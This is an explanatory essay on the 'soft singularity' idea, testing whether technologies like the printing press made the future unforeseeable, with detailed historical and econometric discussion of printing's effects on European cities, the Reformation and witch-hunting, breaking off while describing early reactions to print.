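# The "soft singularity": whether technologies like the printing press made the future unforeseeable

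## What does the "soft singularity" idea claim?

In a soft singularity, a new technology transforms society without superhuman intelligence. People still direct and understand the technology, but nobody could have foreseen its main consequences at the start. Writers who think such transformations have already happened usually cite language, writing, printing or the machines of the industrial revolution. They are responding to the more familiar prediction of a hard singularity, a coming transition in which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable, and perhaps incomprehensible, to people alive today.

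The phrase "soft singularity" has no settled definition, and some writers use it for a different idea. It is also easy to confuse with "soft takeoff", a transition to superhuman intelligence that takes years instead of days or hours but is still a hard singularity.

### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

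This is a single remembered sentence. Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the first draft, that a deadline had made him write it in haste. The remark follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science, so the two men may have been talking about ways of life as much as about inventions. Ulam does not mention prediction or machines that outthink people. His point is that the old way of living could not continue, which does not mean that nobody could know what would replace it.

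In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite. Arbitrarily close to the point, the function still comes near every possible value. A page later, Ulam uses another term from the same branch of mathematics. He says that von Neumann, who knew ancient history in minute detail, made forecasts by a kind of "analytic continuation", the procedure that extends a function beyond the region where it is already known. Analytic continuation cannot extend a function through a singularity, but it is unclear whether Ulam meant to connect the two terms. Ulam reports that von Neumann correctly forecast most of the political events that led to the Second World War and the military events during it, but was wrong in thinking a new calamity extremely likely soon afterwards.

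Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature he surveyed for *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He complained that writers conflated them, including Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician whose 1993 essay made the term popular.

| Sandberg's name for it | What the singularity is |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
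| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
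| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast within a finite time (few people believe this) |

The soft idea rests on two of these, the prediction horizon and the phase transition. In Sandberg's wording, either rapid change or superhuman intelligence can produce a prediction horizon, and the soft idea needs only rapid change. This wording is hard to test because there is no date after which everything is unpredictable. A more usable version defines the horizon for a particular quantity, as the time beyond which forecasts of that quantity do no better than a stated baseline, such as the assumption that nothing will change. The population of a country and the fashions of its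 capital may then have very different horizons in the same year.

Sandberg draws on biology to describe the phase transition. Single cells joined into many-celled bodies, and animals joined into societies, each time with a new level of control above the old units. He warns that the model is largely qualitative and that the transition is undefined without a detailed account of how the parts behave. He also leaves open whether similar circumstances would produce similar forms of organisation. If they did, someone who had studied one transition could say something useful about the next.

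A soft singularity requires both a phase transition, meaning a new order of things, and a prediction horizon, meaning that people could not foresee that order. Either can occur without the other. Any cook can forecast that a pan of water will boil, which is a phase transition, while nobody can forecast next month's weather in detail even though the atmosphere is not reorganising itself.

### The kind of technology involved

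Not every invention is a candidate. The technologies on these writers' lists mostly resemble what economists call general-purpose technologies, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg launched in a paper circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau restate the paper's three criteria: the technology should spread to most sectors, keep improving and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make further inventions easier in the fields that adopt it.

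Electricity is the standard example. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey trace one chain of its effects in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove all the machines, and those that used the most power had to be near it. Electric motors let each machine have its own drive, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. That arrangement, together with tools that could cut hardened steel, helped lead to Ford's assembly line, which helped lead to the family car and then the suburb. Economists call such later developments complementary inventions, meaning the techniques, businesses or institutions that a technology needs, or makes possible, before its larger effects appear.

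Printing is a less obvious member of the class, because a press only reproduces words and pictures. Bekar and colleagues deal with this by offering two definitions. The narrower one requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy, while the broader one requires only that it be widely used across most of the economy. Printing, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship meet the broader definition, which the three economists prefer because it lets them study how several such technologies interact.

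In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the book in which the same three economists set out their case at length, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) objected that electric power and microprocessors are direct inputs into making many other goods, whereas a press produces one final product, even if readers put it to many uses. He asked, in effect, why the screw or the pulley should not be on the list if printing is. His objection is more about how neatly the category is defined than about forecasting, since people in other trades could build on printed matter whether it was an input or a product. Mokyr also repeats, with approval, the book's remark that printing was radical in its use but not in its technique. It recombined known ideas, and the minting of coins was one of its precursors. A craftsman of the time could therefore understand the machine, as the definition of a soft singularity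 requires.

### Kelly: visible only in retrospect

Kevin Kelly, executive editor of *Wired* for most of the 1990s, put forward one of the two fullest versions of the idea in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his website The Technium. Most of the essay attacks the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hard singularity, but Kelly grants that the notion captures something real. He writes, "Language is a singularity of sorts, as was writing," and holds that the people who acquired them noticed nothing. He illustrates this with a friend's joke in which a caveman announces that they are all talking, and the others ask what he means and whether he has been drinking. In Kelly's account, people can perceive a new level of organisation only after they have reached it, and the change feels smooth to those living through it.

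The joke is Kelly's only evidence about language, and there could hardly be better evidence, since nobody recorded the event. He also describes change that people don't perceive while it is under way, but the soft idea needs change that they can't predict. Parents, for example, do not see a child growing from one day to the next, yet they can forecast the child's adult height fairly well.

Kelly's other argument is that an exponential curve looks about to explode at the right-hand edge of a chart, wherever the chart ends. If a quantity grows as f(t) = e^(rt), where r is the growth rate, then moving the end of the chart by s years gives f(t + s) = e^(rs) × f(t). This is the same curve multiplied by a constant, so it looks identical once the vertical axis is rescaled. If the quantity doubles every ten years, the last ten years always account for half the height of the chart and the last twenty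 for three quarters, whether the chart ends in 1800 or 2000. Kelly uses the example of Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which stopped some thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly adds that a chart drawn in 1800 would have placed it in 1800.

This argument is decisive against anyone who reads a date off an exponential curve, but it does not apply to growth that is faster than exponential. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, in which X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its rate of increase, g is a constant, and φ is how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ = 1, growth is exponential and no moment is special, but when φ is above 1, the stock becomes infinite at a definite time. For example, if φ = 2, the solution is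 X = 1/(g(T − t)), and the curve itself determines the date T. Accepting such a date doesn't require believing that knowledge will become infinite, since Sandberg cites the view that it marks an abrupt change of regime at which the equation stops applying.

When Kelly republished the essay on Substack, a reader pointed out a different weakness. The reader wrote that phase transitions do not depend on the rate of change. They occur when the rules of coordination shift abruptly while the underlying variable changes smoothly, as when water warming at a steady rate turns to steam at a particular temperature. A transition therefore remains possible even if the rate of growth is not special at any point on the curve. Kelly agreed, said he had confused the transition with the intelligence explosion, and added that a phase transition could come any day, long before the "singularity" of the AI debate.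 This concession resolves an inconsistency in his essay, which had called the singularity an illusion created by the charts but also treated language as a real singularity, a claim that did not depend on the growth curve.

Kelly named the idea later, in a Newsweek interview about his book *The Inevitable* (2016). He called Kurzweil's version of the singularity very unlikely but said he believed in "a soft version of the singularity", like the one humans had with language, whose inventors could not foresee the world that followed. He thought the next one might come when seven billion people are linked to trillions of machines and AIs, and that things might then happen that people cannot even be aware of.

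### Shalizi: the industrial revolution as the Singularity

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, gives an actual period. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short post on his blog, holds that the Singularity has happened, that its usual name is the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the close of 1918. (In physics an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it.) He goes through the features that people expect of the coming Singularity and ticks each one off:

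- technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it far;
- human life changed profoundly and disorientingly, from ecology to mentality;
- the old limits of space and time fell away;
- people embraced the fusion of humanity and machines;
- vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exerting control appeared, which he identifies as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy;
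- those systems drew more and more of the world into their sphere.

Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", and the post is partly a joke at the expense of science fiction. He argues rather well that the hard singularity's advertised features are not new, but his argument about foresight is thin. Only the first item concerns prediction, and he names no genius and no failed forecast in it. The other items describe how large and strange the change was, which doesn't show that it was unforeseeable.

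The economic historian Brad DeLong takes the idea seriously in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He argues that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background. Since then, changes in how people make and use things have driven the rest of history. He also points out that the change is unfinished, since only about a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with income per head above $20,000 a year when he wrote. This makes it an odd sort of threshold, because it began around 1750 and still has not reached everyone.

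It is also hard to attribute to one technology. By Mokyr's account, Lipsey and his co-authors regard steam as the only general-purpose technology of the years 1760 to 1830, and as a relatively minor factor in the industrial revolution. Shalizi's case is about an age rather than a machine. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson comes closer to making a case about printing. He starts his curve of change five hundred years ago, with print and the European discovery of the Americas, and has it rise sharply at the turn of the twentieth century. It kept steepening through his mother's lifetime, which began with steamboats and sheet music and took in radio, television and air travel. In his view, it has flattened since then. His singularity therefore matches the inflexion point on Sandberg's list, after which change slows down.

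### Other uses of the label

Roy Christopher, a writer on media, uses the term "soft singularity" in a sense unrelated to forecasting. *The Soft Singularity* starts from a remark by Tristan Harris, a former Google developer, in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). Harris distinguished the point at which technology overcomes human strengths from the lower point at which it overcomes human weaknesses. Christopher calls the lower point the soft singularity. His favourite example is the escalator, which was built to add to a climber's effort but is used by people who stand still. He also cites spellcheck, which removes the reason to learn to spell.

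In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from past trends. He compares the next one with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but thinks he can say something about what it will look like. Makrehchi (2025) holds that no earlier transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because societies eventually learned to govern disruptive changes through new norms and institutions. This is compatible with much of what Kelly and Shalizi believe, since people may learn to govern a change that none of them foresaw.

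### Unforeseen, unforeseeable, incomprehensible

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "unpredictable" for three claims of different strength: that an event was unforeseen, unforeseeable, or incomprehensible. Suppose a family comes home to a flooded kitchen. If the washing machine hose had been dripping for a month and nobody thought about it, the flood was unforeseen, because anyone could have predicted it but no one did. If the hose was new and had a flaw hidden inside the rubber, the flood was unforeseeable, because no evidence available that morning would have let anyone predict it. The family would still have understood a phone call warning them that the kitchen would be under water by evening. Their cat could not have understood any such warning, so the flood was incomprehensible to the cat.

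Discussions of singularities easily shift between stronger and weaker claims. *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future*, on the blog Fabius Maximus, reprints an exercise in which DeLong asked his twelve-year-old to describe her day in a letter to people who lived before farming. She wrote one paragraph, about dancing to her iPod when a friend drove up in a minivan to invite her to the film *Wedding Crashers*. She then refused to continue, saying the task was impossible because the Singularity lay in the past. DeLong partly agreed. He thought the readers would understand the dancing, the friendship and the parental permission, but that "wedding crasher" would baffle someone who had spent her life in a band of forty. The obstacle, though, is the length of the explanation, since a child of that band brought up in California would presumably have understood the term.

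The past cases mostly do not support the third and strongest claim, that people at the time could not have understood the outcome even if someone had described it to them. Language may be an exception, but only because nobody could be told anything before it existed. A soft singularity, as defined above, requires the middle claim, that people at the time could have understood the outcome but knew nothing that would have led them to predict it.

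### The argument in steps

Neither Kelly nor Shalizi sets out premises. Put in order, the reasoning that their examples suggest is this:

1. Some technologies have transformed society.
2. People who lived while those technologies spread did not foresee how.
3. They could not have foreseen it from the evidence they had.
4. The cause lies in the kind of technology.
5. So forecasts that reach beyond the spread of the next such technology will fail.

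Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 can be checked against written records, at least for technologies that arrived after people could write down their expectations, and a single accurate prediction can count against it. Premise 3 is much harder to establish. Finding no prediction in old books shows only that the outcome was unforeseen. To argue that it was unforeseeable, a historian has to work out what a well-informed person could have known and show that it did not point towards what happened. But hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known, makes premise 3 look weaker than it may be.

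Premise 4 extends the argument from history to the future, but the economists' own examples cast doubt on it. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology, used from astronomy to shop tills, yet lasers caused no great upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. Some general-purpose technologies were also more surprising than others. Computers and the internet, which their inventors often meant for specific uses, became general-purpose unexpectedly, whereas observers recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early. If a certain kind of technology makes the future unforeseeable, it must be a narrower kind than general-purpose technology.

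Whether the conclusion holds depends on what is being forecast. Kelly himself told Newsweek that long-term trends are predictable but particular products and institutions are not. He suggested that other planets would have telephone systems but not the iPhone, and that the internet was inevitable but Twitter was not. On that view, step 5 holds for which companies a new technology will make rich, but not for the technology's broad effects.

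## What did the printing press change?

Europe changed greatly in the century after Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, around 1450, but it is hard to say how much of the change came from printing. In that century the Ottomans also took Constantinople, Europeans reached the Americas and the Renaissance peaked, so most later developments have several possible causes. A list of what happened after 1450 therefore does little to support premise 1. Economists have found better evidence by comparing cities that had a press early with similar cities that did not.

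### How the technique worked and spread

A printer assembled a page from separate metal letters, inked them and pressed paper against them once for each copy. He could then reuse the letters for the next page. Making the letters was the difficult part, because a workshop needed thousands of them, all of the same height so that each would touch the paper. Dittmar (2011) explains in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that the metal had to be hard but workable, free of pores, resistant to corrosion, and able to cool without warping. Printers used a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony that met these requirements, and kept the recipe secret. They also developed an oily ink that would cling to metal.

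Gutenberg may not have completed the method himself. In the usual account, he cast every copy of a letter from a single mould, so every "a" on a page was identical. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Adrienne Fairhall tested this by computer on a papal decree that Gutenberg printed in 1456 and found hundreds of different versions of each letter. He may have cast only a few letters at a time, in which case other printers may have worked out how to produce type in quantity.

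Secrecy slowed the spread of printing but did not stop it. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take a press apart and destroy the evidence of their work. But his assistants and their apprentices moved away and set up their own shops. By 1500 there were presses in 205 cities, about one in nine cities in the countries Dittmar covers. Italy had 56 of these cities, Germany 40 and England three.

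No guild controlled the new trade, but a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Many printers wandered from town to town until they found someone to finance them, and luck played a large part in where they settled. The first press in Paris was a noncommercial project of two Sorbonne professors. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press at the end of the century.

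### More books at lower prices

The European book trade predates the printing press. Universities and lay readers were already the main source of demand in the later Middle Ages. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates that Western Europe's output of manuscripts and printed books grew by about 1 per cent a year on average from the sixth century to the eighteenth. The scale of production changed after 1450. Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century, according to a passage from the article quoted by Our World in Data.

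Estimates of how many books were printed in the first fifty years of printing differ widely. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) gives nearly 8 million by 1500, citing the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. *What is an Incunabulum?*, by the economic historian Johan Fourie, gives about 20 million for the same period and almost 200 million for the following century. (An incunabulum is a book printed before 1501.) Even on the lower figure, printers may have made more books in fifty years than scribes had made in the previous thousand.

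Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In a Dutch series that Dittmar cites, they then took three hundred years to halve. Printing technique hardly changed over those three centuries, so most of the saving came within a single lifetime. Both the press and cheaper paper contributed to the saving.

Cheap books did not reach everyone. Transport and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. If readers in Strasbourg wanted a work published in Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer usually set the text again instead of importing copies. Thomas Platter, who later became a professor and a printer, recalled a school in the early 1500s where nobody had a printed book. The teachers dictated each text before explaining it, and the pupils carried home thick volumes of notes.

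Printing may also have taught more people to read, but this is less certain than the figures suggest. Buringh and Van Zanden attribute the rise in output to lower prices and higher literacy, but they did not measure literacy directly. According to Baselight's notes on *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, they estimated literacy rates from the number of books per person and book prices. They assumed an elasticity of demand of 1.4, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by about 1.4 per cent. In effect, they attributed any growth that price could not explain to new readers.

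The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the price falls to a third of its old level, an elasticity of 1.4 multiplies purchases by 3^1.4, or about 4.7. An elasticity of 2 would multiply them by 9, and the estimated growth in literacy would be only about half as large. These literacy rates are also derived from the number of books, so using them as evidence of what printing did would be circular.

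### Did printing make cities grow?

Printed matter was hard to transport, so its benefits should have been greatest in the cities that produced it. Dittmar uses population as a proxy for prosperity because income figures do not exist. He finds that cities with a press before 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more over the following century than cities without one. The gap remains about the same when he controls for size, ports, universities, political institutions and other influences on growth. In the century before 1500, the cities with presses had not grown faster than the others by a statistically significant margin.

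This comparison is still imperfect because printers chose where to settle, and they may have picked towns that were about to prosper for reasons historians can no longer observe. Economists handle this problem with an instrument, something that affected who got the technology but could not have affected the outcome in any other way. Dittmar uses distance from Mainz. The first printers came from there and spread outwards, so a nearby city was more likely to get a press than a similar city farther away. If distance from Mainz had no other effect on growth, it distributed presses a little like a lottery would.

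The calculation uses 410 cities and has two parts. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of an early press by about 4 percentage points. It also lowered the city's growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 2 per cent. If distance affected growth only through the press, the effect of a press is the second relationship divided by the first:

effect of a press = (effect of distance on growth) ÷ (effect of distance on having a press) = −0.03 ÷ −0.06 = 0.5

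Distances and growth are both in natural logarithms. Using unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58, which means a press added about 78 per cent to a city's population over the century.

That number is very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.29, so the data are compatible with anything from about 1 per cent to more than 200 per cent. Dittmar checks the method in two ways. He replaces Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in turn, and none gives a significant result, which is reassuring. He also reports that distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with growth between 1400 and 1500, before the press could have mattered. But his estimate for that century is −0.05, which is further from zero than the −0.03 for the century after it, and it is insignificant only because it is so uncertain. (An earlier version of his article, with different controls, found the opposite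 sign.) Rubin, who uses the same instrument for another purpose, finds no link between distance from Mainz and city growth in either century, though his sample covers only regions where some cities turned Protestant. The figure of 20 points is therefore better supported than the figure of 78.

Almost all of the advantage was in ports. Dittmar connects this with a new kind of book, the printed manual for merchants. The earliest known printed mathematics textbook, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young men going into trade. Hundreds of similar manuals followed over the next seventy years, teaching readers to convert currencies, work out interest and divide profits. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Merchants in ports had the most to gain from such skills because carrying goods by water was cheap.

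This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only 16 ports with early presses. Taken literally, the estimate means that a press made a port about four times as large by 1600 as it would otherwise have been, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Also, deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants. Some of the growth of printing cities may therefore have been a loss to other places.

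### Printing and the Reformation

In 1517 Martin Luther, a theologian in Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences and other practices. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. His supporters favoured pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who could not read. They also sold broadsheets with rude pictures of the pope.

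Historians have long disagreed about how much this mattered. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought highly of the press in general but refused to revive "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". Preachers could spread the new doctrine from the pulpit without pamphlets, and many city councils and princes had political reasons to welcome it.

Rubin put the thesis to a statistical test. He recorded whether cities in Central and Western Europe were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600, and whether they had a press by 1500. Without any adjustment, the cities with presses were less likely to be Protestant. This is misleading, because printers preferred large cities and those with a bishop, and such places tended to stay Catholic. Rubin therefore allowed for size, political status, bishops, universities, trade and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg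 and Zürich. He then used distance from Mainz as an instrument. His estimates of how much a press raised the chance that a city was Protestant, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Year | With controls only | With controls and the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

Rubin attributes the gap between the columns to the Church, which was one of the early printers' best customers, ordering prayer books, decrees and indulgences. Places where the Church was strong therefore attracted presses but resisted Luther, so an ordinary comparison understates the presses' effect. He takes the decline over time as a sign that printing mattered most while the movement was new, before politics and the Catholic counter-offensive settled each territory's religion.

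The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the instrument, which multiplies the estimate for 1560 by more than four. Countries where every city had the same religion, such as Spain and Italy, drop out of the calculation. Most of the remaining cities lay in the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mainly German territories under an elected emperor, and distance from Mainz predicts early presses less well within the Empire alone. The effect for 1600 disappeared when Rubin used a different statistical method, but in the abstract of the published article, Rubin (2014) still reports an increase of at least 29 points for that year. On this evidence, early presses probably did help Protestantism spread, especially in its first decades, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

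The Reformation also changed printing. Before 1500, 72 per cent of printed books were in Latin. In the decades after Luther, works in German became common throughout the Empire, and Protestant printing cities opened more German-language schools than Catholic ones did. The religious wars that followed undid some of the benefits of the press. German printers' output fell by roughly 80 per cent during the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648). Dittmar measures the growth advantage of printing cities from 1500 to 1800 at only 7 points, before adjusting for other influences, and suggests that such wars help explain why it is so small.

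### Witch-hunting by the book

Print also spread religious ideas about witches. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but large-scale persecution began only after printing did. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook that portrayed witches as conspirators in league with the devil and taught judges how to question and convict them. By 1650, printers in nine cities had published 28 editions. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft, and about half of them died as a result.

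In records from 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1650, the odds that a city would hold its first trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had issued nearly three editions of the book in the previous ten years than when they had issued one. Living near a city that printed the book made no difference. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the link with recent editions shows only that periods with more editions also had more first trials. Something else about those periods may have been responsible.

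The example of other cities also mattered. Trials nearby made a city more likely to hold its first witch trial, as did trade with well-connected cities. Kramer's theory of witchcraft was older than the press, but printing spread it beyond the small circle of theologians and inquisitors who already knew it. The case that printing encouraged the trials is reasonable, but weaker than the case for the Reformation, because it has no equivalent of the distance from Mainz to help separate the effect of printing from other causes.

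### Eisenstein, Johns and the reliability of print

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Eisenstein made the larger claim that printing transformed both religion and science by changing how Europeans accumulated knowledge. She argued that it did this by standardizing texts, preserving them and spreading them widely.

A table of planetary positions shows how this could work. When scribes copy such a table, each new copy adds mistakes, and an astronomer who finds a wrong number cannot tell whether the author or a scribe made the error. If several hundred astronomers own the same printed page, one of them can report the mistake by page and line, and the printer can correct it in the next edition. Copying then tends to improve a text over time instead of damaging it. A text that exists in hundreds of copies is also unlikely to be lost in a fire. And a scholar who can afford many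 books can compare authorities and notice where they disagree, which Eisenstein called "combinatory intellectual activity".

She also thought that printing brought people together in new ways. In a printer's workshop, scholars dealt with craftsmen and merchants they would rarely have met at a university. Readers could also quietly join causes that had no supporters in their own parish.

Adrian Johns challenged this account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were not naturally uniform or reliable. Printers pirated and changed each other's work, so a buyer could not be sure that a book contained what its author had written. Readers came to trust print because people made it trustworthy through the reputations of particular booksellers and the rules of the trade. This took a long time, and copying by hand survived alongside printing for well over a century.

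Eisenstein and Johns debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein maintained that the move from hand copying to printing was itself a revolution. Johns wanted historians to explain how people made print reliable, whereas Eisenstein had treated reliability as a property of print.

Some of the evidence about early printing favours Johns. The letters within Gutenberg's decree of 1456 were not standard. Printers also tended to reset texts locally, so readers in Strasbourg and Wittenberg often had different editions of the same work, each of which could introduce its own errors.

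But the objection weakens Eisenstein's account of science more than her account of religion. An astronomical table is of little use if nobody can trust its numbers. A pamphlet against the pope had to be cheap and appear quickly, but it did not have to be accurate or identical in every city. Rubin makes much the same point when he discusses Johns, since his own argument depends only on the speed of the press.

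Practical knowledge also depended less on print than one might expect, because industrial techniques in this period travelled mainly with skilled workers. Printing itself spread this way. The earliest known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, ninety years after Gutenberg, and by then printers had carried the method across Europe in person.

### The same technique in other places

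Johns's argument is related to a more general objection, that accounts like Eisenstein's rest on technological determinism, the view that a technology's properties decide what a society does with it. Movable type had different effects in different places, which is evidence against this view of printing.

Printing was centuries old in East Asia when Gutenberg began. Chinese printers made movable type out of baked clay in the eleventh century, and Koreans cast metal type before Gutenberg was born. In both countries, movable type failed to replace the older method, in which a craftsman carved a whole page into a block of wood.

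One reason is the script. A printer of Latin or German needed perhaps a few hundred different pieces of type at most, and used the same ones on every page. A printer of Chinese needed thousands, many of which he would seldom use, so Gutenberg's method saved him much less. He could also keep carved woodblocks and print more copies whenever the first ones sold out. China built a large book trade this way, without Gutenberg's invention. In Korea, where educated people also wrote in Chinese characters, the royal court did much of the printing with metal type and had little reason to sell to a wide public.

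The Ottoman Empire had access to European printing techniques for more than two centuries before it used them widely for its main languages. Jewish refugees from Spain set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul around the end of the fifteenth century, but the city's first press for Turkish in Arabic script did not publish a book until 1729.

Several explanations are possible. Arabic type is more expensive to produce because the letters join together and change shape within a word. Scribes had an interest in protecting their trade, and readers may have been content with what the scribes supplied. A sultan who relied on religious scholars to support his authority also had little to gain from a device that might weaken them. The Hebrew press shows that at least some people in the capital knew how to print.

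Differences appeared within Europe too. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Naked Capitalism, 2015) presents a study of more than 190 cities and towns in central Europe that compared how many printing firms each had on the eve of the Reformation. Only 55 had any printing before 1517. Those with more firms later printed more Protestant works, even after allowing for how much they had printed before and on what subjects. One or two printers who controlled a market could avoid controversial books, but when several competed, each found it harder to leave a profitable pamphlet to a rival.

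These comparisons refute the strict form of determinism, but they do not show that printing had no effect. Fertiliser may improve crops only in fields that get enough rain, yet still make a difference there. Similarly, Dittmar and Rubin measure the effect of a press among European cities that had alphabetic scripts, many competing governments and little regulation of the new trade. Their results cannot be applied to Korea or Istanbul. Even someone who understood the machine perfectly would have needed to understand the society around it to predict its effects.

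### How much of the change was due to printing?

Comparing cities measures only the difference between those that had a press early and those that did not, so it cannot show what Europe would have been like without the press. If pamphlets from Strasbourg also converted readers in a town with no printer, the comparison leaves out that part of the effect. If a printing city grew by drawing people away from its neighbours, the comparison counts the neighbours' loss as part of the city's gain. Rubin's figures are therefore about which cities became Protestant, and cannot show whether the Reformation would have succeeded without printing.

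Economists who study whole countries find almost no effect from printing. Gregory Clark has argued that its effect on Europe's overall productivity was too small to measure because books were a tiny part of the economy. Dittmar answers that economists could not find the effect of computers in the productivity figures either until the mid-1990s. This is a fair reason not to treat the failure to find an effect as proof that there was none, but it is not evidence that printing made Europe as a whole richer.

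The safest conclusion is that printing made books far cheaper and more numerous, since this follows directly from how the technique worked and began as soon as printers adopted it. Early presses probably also helped Protestantism win cities in the Holy Roman Empire, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Some evidence suggests that they helped ports grow, but it rests on few cases. The effects on literacy, science, witch-hunting and general prosperity are still disputed. Premise 1 is true of printing if it means that the press was one important cause of a transformation, because the division of western Christianity would qualify on its own. It is much harder to defend if it means that the press alone produced the modern world.

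## What did people expect of printing as it spread?

The change that printing helped bring about, however large, counts as a soft singularity only if people could not foresee it. Premise 2 is that people living while the technology spread did not foresee its effects, and premise 3 is that they could not have done so from the evidence they had. Printing is a good test of both because people began writing down their opinions of it within about twenty years of Gutenberg's first books.

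Eisenstein's *Divine Art, Infernal Machine* (2011) traces how the West received printing from Gutenberg's day to the present. She found "little evidence of absolute rejection" and dismissed the familiar tales of hostile monks and accusations of witchcraft as baseless. Churchmen and scholars mostly welcomed the press, although authors often started out grateful to their printers and ended up disgusted with them. Whiki's online reading notes, *Eisenstein 2011*, reproduce key passages.

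### A "holy art"

Bishops wanted their clergy to hold services in the same way, but scribes' copies of the service books differed. In 1457 Nicholas of Cusa, a philosopher, cardinal and bishop, told the synod of his diocese to forbid any change to the text of mass books on pain of excommunication. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, counts him among the first to realise that printing could solve the problem. Nicholas reportedly arranged to bring "this holy art" from Germany to Rome.

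Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, had the same aim. In 1477 he commissioned a printed set of instructions so that his clergy could correct their own manuscripts, but 250 copies were still in stock six years later. Then in 1479 he had three printers from Strasbourg produce a corrected breviary (a book of daily prayers) for the whole diocese. Kawohl thinks Rudolf cared more about having identical copies than about saving money. Printed books in Germany cost about half as much as manuscripts by then, but checking them used up some of the saving.

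Printing gave these bishops what they hoped for, which surprised the people who checked the books. In 1485 proofreaders in Regensburg compared every copy of a new mass book with the original and reported that they all matched, "by a divine miracle as it were". In Freising two years later, several people went through a new breviary copy by copy, apparently without realising that they could check one and apply the corrections to the rest. A uniform service for all Catholic territories took much longer, because the Church did not settle on one until the Council of Trent (1545–1563).

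The Church also found the press useful for printing announcements and indulgences, which promised buyers relief from punishment for sins. In 1456 Pope Calixtus III issued a bull calling for daily prayers to support a campaign against the Ottomans. According to Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz*, printers there probably published the bull in both Latin and German soon after the archbishop allowed its proclamation that October. These uses worked as the clergy expected, but sixty years later Luther used the press to attack the sale of indulgences.

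Italian scholars expected more. The historian Alexander Lee collects their opinions in *The war against printing*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who worked with printers in Rome, thought that even the poorest people could now build a library. The humanist Benedetto Brugnoli estimated that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred had copied in a year, which would mean one printer did the work of at least sixty scribes. Bartolomeo della Fonte, in Florence, thought that ancient texts were less likely to disappear once there were more copies of them. The friar Bernardino da Feltre believed that print had shed so much light that people no longer had any excuse for sin.

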